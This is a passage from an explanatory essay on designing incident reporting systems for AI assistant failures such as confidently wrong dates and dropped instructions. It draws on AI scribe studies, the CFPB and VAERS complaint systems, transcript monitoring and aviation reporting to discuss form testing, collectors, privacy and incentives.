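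Questions about certainty might prompt complaints that users would not otherwise have made. *How experiences become data*, which examined drug trials like those Allen and colleagues studied, found that detailed questions brought out more reports but no additional events that staff attributed to the drugs. That suggests many of the extra reports were noise, though the paper warns that events dismissed individually may prove to be side effects when analysed together. An AI company can separate complaints that users made in question 1 from those they made only after seeing the options, and check whether the second group is confirmed as often. Question 2 also relies on memory, and someone who has just discovered an error may misremember how much she trusted the answer.

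Users also misdiagnose causes. One might write that the company has secretly switched to a cheaper model. The specimen form has no question about the cause, and the cause code stays at "unknown" until an investigator has evidence. The user's theory stays in her verbatim account, and it may contain a clue, such as the day she first noticed a change.

The most serious objection is that a language model used to code the reports may share the faults of the model it monitors. If both wrongly date Parliament's move to Canberra to 1913, the coding model may dismiss the traveller's correct complaint as her mistake. A model from another company might not make that error, but models trained on similar text can share errors. The coding model should record only what the user reported, and a person with a reliable source should decide whether the complaint is correct.

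Staff also need to look for reports that the model has miscoded. Suppose it finds 300 dropped instructions among 10,300 reports, and staff read a random 400 of the other 10,000. If they find eight more dropped instructions, the model has probably missed about 200 and caught only 60% of the total. The sample is small, so the true number of misses could be from about 90 to 390.

Staff would have to deliberately collect test cases for rare failures. *Does one size fit all?*, a study of how to evaluate language models on hospital safety reports, used 47,243 reports from seven of the 26 categories, which together made up 56% of all reports. A model could do well on those and still fail on the other 19, and an unfamiliar failure is more likely to appear in a rare category than a common one.

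### A randomised test of two forms

Before testing which form works better, the company should check that people understand the questions. *Pilot-testing an adverse drug event reporting form* describes a form for reporting drug reactions. Its designers held eight workshops with over 120 doctors and pharmacists to choose the fields and their order, then tried the form on paper.

The test needs faults that the researchers know about. Planting false statements in ordinary users' conversations would be unethical, so the company should recruit volunteers and tell them that the assistant will sometimes make deliberate mistakes, but not which ones or when. When they press thumbs-down, half of them get the specimen form and the other half get an ordinary form with the eight options from question 5 followed by a text box. Both forms attach the same conversation and technical details.

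Over two weeks, each volunteer does five tasks in random order:

| What happens in the task | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The assistant states a wrong date flatly | Reports of confident errors |
| It gives a wrong date with "possibly" | Whether reports distinguish these from ordinary errors |
| It follows an instruction for ten turns, then breaks it without warning | Reports of dropped instructions |
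| It gives a rude reply | Reports of an obvious fault |
| Nothing goes wrong | False complaints |

A few days after each task, the volunteer receives material that would reveal any mistake, such as a page with the right date or a list of the papers in the folder. Without this material, hardly anyone would notice the subtle faults, and neither form could help.

The main outcome is the number of useful reports per 1,000 planted faults of each kind. Dividing by completed forms instead would hide the people whom a longer form drives away. A report is useful if a coder who doesn't know what the researchers planted can identify the fault from it. For the wrong dates, the coder must also be able to tell whether the volunteer took the date as certain. The researchers should also count complaints about the task without a fault, forms that volunteers opened but didn't finish, and the time each form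 took.

If the ordinary form produced useful reports for 5% of the dropped instructions and the specimen form produced them for 8%, the company would need about 1,060 volunteers per form for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The volunteers will be more alert than ordinary users, so their reporting rates won't apply to the real product, though the comparison between the forms might.

The specimen is better if it produces more useful reports of both confident errors and dropped instructions without a similar rise in false complaints. If the two forms do equally well, the company should use the ordinary one because it takes less of people's time. It should also use the ordinary form if the specimen's extra reports come mostly from the task in which nothing went wrong. If the specimen helps only with dropped instructions, the company could add only its question about the earlier message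 to the ordinary form.

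## Who should collect the reports, and what else would they need?

Users can send reports to the company that makes the AI system, to an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or university, or to an outside body, such as a regulator or charity. Dai and colleagues compare these collectors in their framework for aggregated individual reporting, in which people report specific experiences with one system. The collector analyses the reports together over time and acts on certain results.

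| Collector | What it can see | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Transcripts and every change to the product | Repair or withdraw the product | Can ignore the results or keep them secret |
| Organisation using the product | How its people used the answers, and often what happened next | Change its own rules for using the product; press the developer for repairs | Sees only its own users |
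| Outside body | Little beyond the reports | Compare products publicly; apply legal or media pressure | Can't repair anything, and may run out of money |

Suppose the student's university had provided her assistant. The developer could check whether compaction had removed her rule. The university might know that several supervisors had found unexpected papers in literature reviews that month. Only an outside body would be likely to notice that a competitor's assistant had the same fault.

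Outside organizations have had mixed success. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla used a browser extension to collect YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible, especially for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. FairFare, which collects data on ride-share drivers' pay, directly influenced legislation. Dai and colleagues warn that many such projects depend on grants and disappear when the money runs out.

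An outside body also can't count on users to report to it directly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported problems with products. Of these, 81% had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. Most complaints about an AI assistant will therefore probably go to the company whose name is on the screen, and an outside body would have to get them from that company.

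### A hospital's reports on its AI scribe

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that doctors in a large US hospital system sent through Abridge, one such product, between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors commented on 467 of 50,123 appointments, or 0.93%.

The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings. They removed the groups that consisted mainly of praise, sentence fragments or other remarks unrelated to safety, which left 390 comments. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medicines, including misspelled names, wrong doses and vague instructions for changing a dose. Another 37 were mostly about the scribe confusing who had said what, or who was in the room. Doctors also reported that the scribe invented conditions that patients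 didn't have and left out discussions of the risks of surgery.

The doctor was at the appointment and can recognise an invented diagnosis, so a scribe's users are unusually well placed to report subtle errors.

Even so, only 55 of the 470 doctors wrote any comments, and one doctor wrote 151. A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to come largely from one specialist, so it isn't evidence that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. When the researchers kept at most ten comments per doctor, only 101 of the 390 remained. The limit affected just five doctors, which implies that those five had written 339 of the comments. The study is good evidence that these errors happen, but we can't tell from it how common they are, as the researchers acknowledge.

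The software also made mistakes. On its first pass, it put 148 of the 467 comments into a leftover category called "noise", though some of them clearly reported safety problems. Anyone who relied only on the named groups would have missed those reports.

Doctors can correct a draft without reporting the error, and the hospital can find those corrections by comparing the draft with the signed note. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) proposes a way to separate edits that reveal a fault from those that don't, since a doctor may just prefer a different wording. Edits are a valuable source because nobody has to file a report, but they exist only where users revise the system's work, and the traveller copied her date without changing anything.

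A hospital has to rely on the developer to repair the scribe. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the team running another scribe, Hyperscribe, linked 107 comments from clinicians to its own investigations. In one case, the team rewrote the scribe's instructions to make it distinguish past from current medication orders. In others, the team concluded that the scribe was working as designed and that the clinician had expected something else. Those conclusions may be right, but a developer has an interest in reaching them, so the hospital has reason to keep its own copy of the reports.

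### Answering complaints or counting them

Dai and colleagues compare two American systems to show why it is important to analyse reports together. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees banks and lenders, sends each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. This can work well for the person complaining. The CFPB's *Four million complaints* describes a member of the armed forces who could not get false information removed from a credit report until they complained to the bureau.

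VAERS, the vaccine reporting system, exists to find patterns. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors described individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analyses of VAERS reports helped show that the increased risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue analysts could have confirmed this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

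If an AI company handled reports the way the CFPB does, it would tell the traveller that the right year was 1927 and close the case. It might do the same for thousands of other people without noticing that all the wrong answers had sounded certain.

Complaints to the CFPB have probably contributed to enforcement, although Dai and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, insights from its database have never led to enforcement or legislation. CFPB's *The Bureau's Enforcement Work* lists complaints among the sources that can prompt an investigation. PerformLine, a company that sells compliance software, quotes a former CFPB official as saying that complaints "factored heavily" into enforcement.

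But neither source names a case that began with a pattern in the database. Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Complaint Process Database* (2025) reports that a complaint started the investigation of Wells Fargo, which had secretly opened millions of accounts, but that complaint came from a whistleblower and may never have been in the database. So complaints seem to have contributed to enforcement, but it is unclear whether counting them together ever did.

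### Could a company search its transcripts instead?

A developer that stores every conversation may see no need to ask users for reports, because its software can scan millions of transcripts, including those of people who noticed nothing wrong or didn't complain.

Anthropic's Clio does this with a method called k-means clustering. The method represents each conversation as a point, with similar conversations close together, and starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres:

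$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the point for conversation *i*, and *μ*꜀₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of its group. Claude then labels each group. This can reveal uses that nobody at Anthropic had thought of, but the groups are based on topic, so the traveller's conversation would probably end up with others about Australian history, including those in which Claude gave the right date.

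Sidhu and colleagues describe newer systems with several layers. Fast filters check messages as they pass through, slower programs examine the conversations the filters flag, and others periodically search stored logs for failures the filters missed. These systems mainly look for harmful or forbidden content, but a company could also have a language model compare every answer with the user's earlier instructions and look up every date. That would probably have caught the student's outside paper and the traveller's 1913 date.

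The objection is therefore largely right about dropped instructions and about facts that anyone can look up. A company that has the transcripts shouldn't wait for complaints about either. But a transcript normally doesn't contain:

- whether an answer proved wrong later, for example because the garage found a different fault in the car
- what the user believed and did because of the answer
- what happened to people who never used the system, such as a patient whose notes contain the wrong dose

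Health records can fill some of these gaps. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes a study of psychiatric notes in Denmark that found 38 cases in which using a chatbot had harmed a patient, for instance by strengthening delusions. A developer might have had some of these patients' conversations with the chatbot, but not the psychiatrist's notes.

Some developers don't have the conversations either. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggle to observe what goes wrong. They recommend collecting reports from everyone who builds on or deploys a model, as well as from its maker.

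Incidents in Microsoft's AI cloud services give some idea of how much automated monitoring can miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed those from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services, and automated monitors reported the rest. False alarms made up 6.6% of people's reports and 11.0% of the monitors' reports.

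These figures apply only partly to ChatGPT or Claude. Both Microsoft's engineers and its customers reported incidents. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones for ordinary cloud services. Also, 85.5% of the severe incidents that the researchers studied in detail were slow or unavailable services and failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output or faulty content filters.

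The monitors tracked metrics such as failure rates and response times, so software that reads the answers might do much better. But the researchers note that users were often the ones who found bad output. The percentages also leave out every failure that neither people nor monitors detected, and those may be most of the overconfidence failures.

### Privacy

Someone who files a report chooses to show a conversation to the company, whereas a search of all transcripts includes people who made no such choice. Removing names only partly protects them, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that identify people in such data. When a doctor reports a problem with an AI medical scribe, much of the private information in the report belongs to the patient.

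An outside body wouldn't need most of the transcripts. The developer could send it each report's code, date and product version, and add the conversation only if the user agreed. But the outside body would then depend on the developer to code reports correctly, and a developer could file dropped instructions under "user misunderstanding". To check for this, the outside body could choose 50 reports at random each month and ask the users who filed them for permission to read the conversations.

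### False and coordinated reports

The CFPB's database shows how badly outside pressures can distort a complaint system. Complaints about credit reports rose from over 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. The CFPB attributes this partly to firms that file complaints as part of a paid credit-repair service, social media influencers who encourage followers to complain, and AI tools that act for individuals. It concluded that it couldn't rely on the data to reflect what consumers experience.

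Many of the complaints still seem to have had some basis. In 2025 the three big credit-reporting agencies closed 2.1 million of them with non-monetary relief, such as a correction, up from 1.3 million the year before. These numbers are rough because companies used the closing categories differently.

On 14 August 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced that it would stop publishing complainants' own accounts. The bureau argued that the accounts are unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations* (2026). A consumer advocate quoted in NCLC's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* replied that keeping the details from the public lets problems "fester and grow".

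The bureau's description is accurate, but it fits almost any spontaneous reporting system, including those that drug regulators rely on. The decision also prevents outsiders from sorting new complaints by their wording, which is how researchers found reports of menstrual changes in the comments on the CDC's vaccine survey.

AI companies could face similar campaigns, for example from users angry about a price increase. A developer can check that a reported conversation took place and count users instead of reports, so one person with 151 complaints counts once. An outside body could do the same if the product gave each report a code, like the feedback IDs in Claude Code, and the developer confirmed which codes were genuine. These checks wouldn't stop people from deliberately provoking real failures, so the developer would still need a random sample to see whether ordinary users have the same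 problem.

### Reasons not to record a fault

A company that documents a fault may create evidence for a future lawsuit. Wei and Heim cite research showing that firms may deliberately keep fewer records for this reason. Missing records would especially hinder investigations of dropped instructions, because investigators can't establish what happened unless the company has saved the text the model received.

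Exemptions in reporting laws can also backfire. Some US states didn't require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. If a law required AI companies to report only the dropped instructions they had confirmed, they would have a reason not to confirm any. Matias and Zhang say New York's RAISE Act similarly gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

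American aviation reduced this fear by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish. The aviation regulator pays for a confidential reporting system, but NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs it. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to penalise anyone. The system has received over two million reports since 1975.

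Copying the aviation reporting system doesn't always work. When the railway regulator set up a similar one, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim suspect that AI would be more like the railways, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share information about their models. AI would also differ from aviation in who needs protection. A pilot may be reporting her own mistake, but the traveller has nothing to fear from reporting a wrong date. The developer's staff might need protection before they would write down what they had found.

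### What an outside body would need from developers

Even honest and complete reports can't show which of two products is worse. Here is an invented comparison of two assistants over one month:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed reports of dropped instructions | 900 | 300 |
| Conversations with a lasting instruction | 3,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Reports per 1,000 such conversations | 0.3 | 0.6 |
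| Share of failures that users report | 0.5% | 2% |
| Estimated conversations with a failure | 180,000 | 15,000 |
| Share of conversations with a failure | 6% | 3% |

A has three times as many reports as B, but B has twice as many per conversation. B's users also report a larger share of the failures, and after correcting for this, A's failure rate is twice B's. An outside body could count the reports in the first row by itself, but it would need the developers to provide the number of conversations in the second row. The reporting shares in the fourth row would have to come from checking a random sample.

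For driverless cars, California's mileage rule provides the denominator for incident rates. The AI Incident Database alone would be a poor substitute, since Abraham and colleagues found only 75 driverless-car incidents in it over almost eleven years, and none in 57% of the months.

A similar rule for AI assistants would need careful definitions. Companies are unlikely to disagree about the length of a mile, but they might disagree about whether "keep it short" counts as a lasting instruction. Counting easy instructions like this one would make the failure rate look lower. The outside body would have to define "lasting instruction" and check how each company applied the definition. For overconfidence, it would need the number of answers at each level of expressed confidence, all scored by the same method.

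### Choices that remain open

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation and medicines, and identified seven dimensions on which they differ. Each leaves a question open for the two failures:

| Dimension | Options | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning; accountability | Can one system serve both? |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, employees, companies, governments and others | Must companies pass on what users tell them? |
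| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Where does a false belief belong? |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard; situation that exposes people to it; near miss; harm | Does an error count if nobody acted on it? |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Should the law require rates as well as single incidents? |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous | How can investigators ask an anonymous user for the missing instruction? |
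| What happens afterwards | Sharing; publication; audit; regulatory action | Who can make a developer act? |

Wei and Heim find that systems seldom combine learning with accountability, because people are less candid with an organisation that can fine them. This is a reason to use separate channels. Developers could send coded reports and denominators to a body that cannot punish them, while a regulator audited whether they reported honestly. The regulator might not need new powers, since Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing authorities could deal with some of the risks identified through the reports.

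Near misses matter because serious harm is rare. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, and less than 1% did major harm. If AI failures are similar, a system that accepts only reports of serious harm will exclude nearly all the useful evidence. But if it accepts every wrong date, staff will have too much to read. A workable compromise might be for developers to accept reports of any failure, then send the outside body full reports of serious harm and new patterns, and only monthly counts of minor failures.
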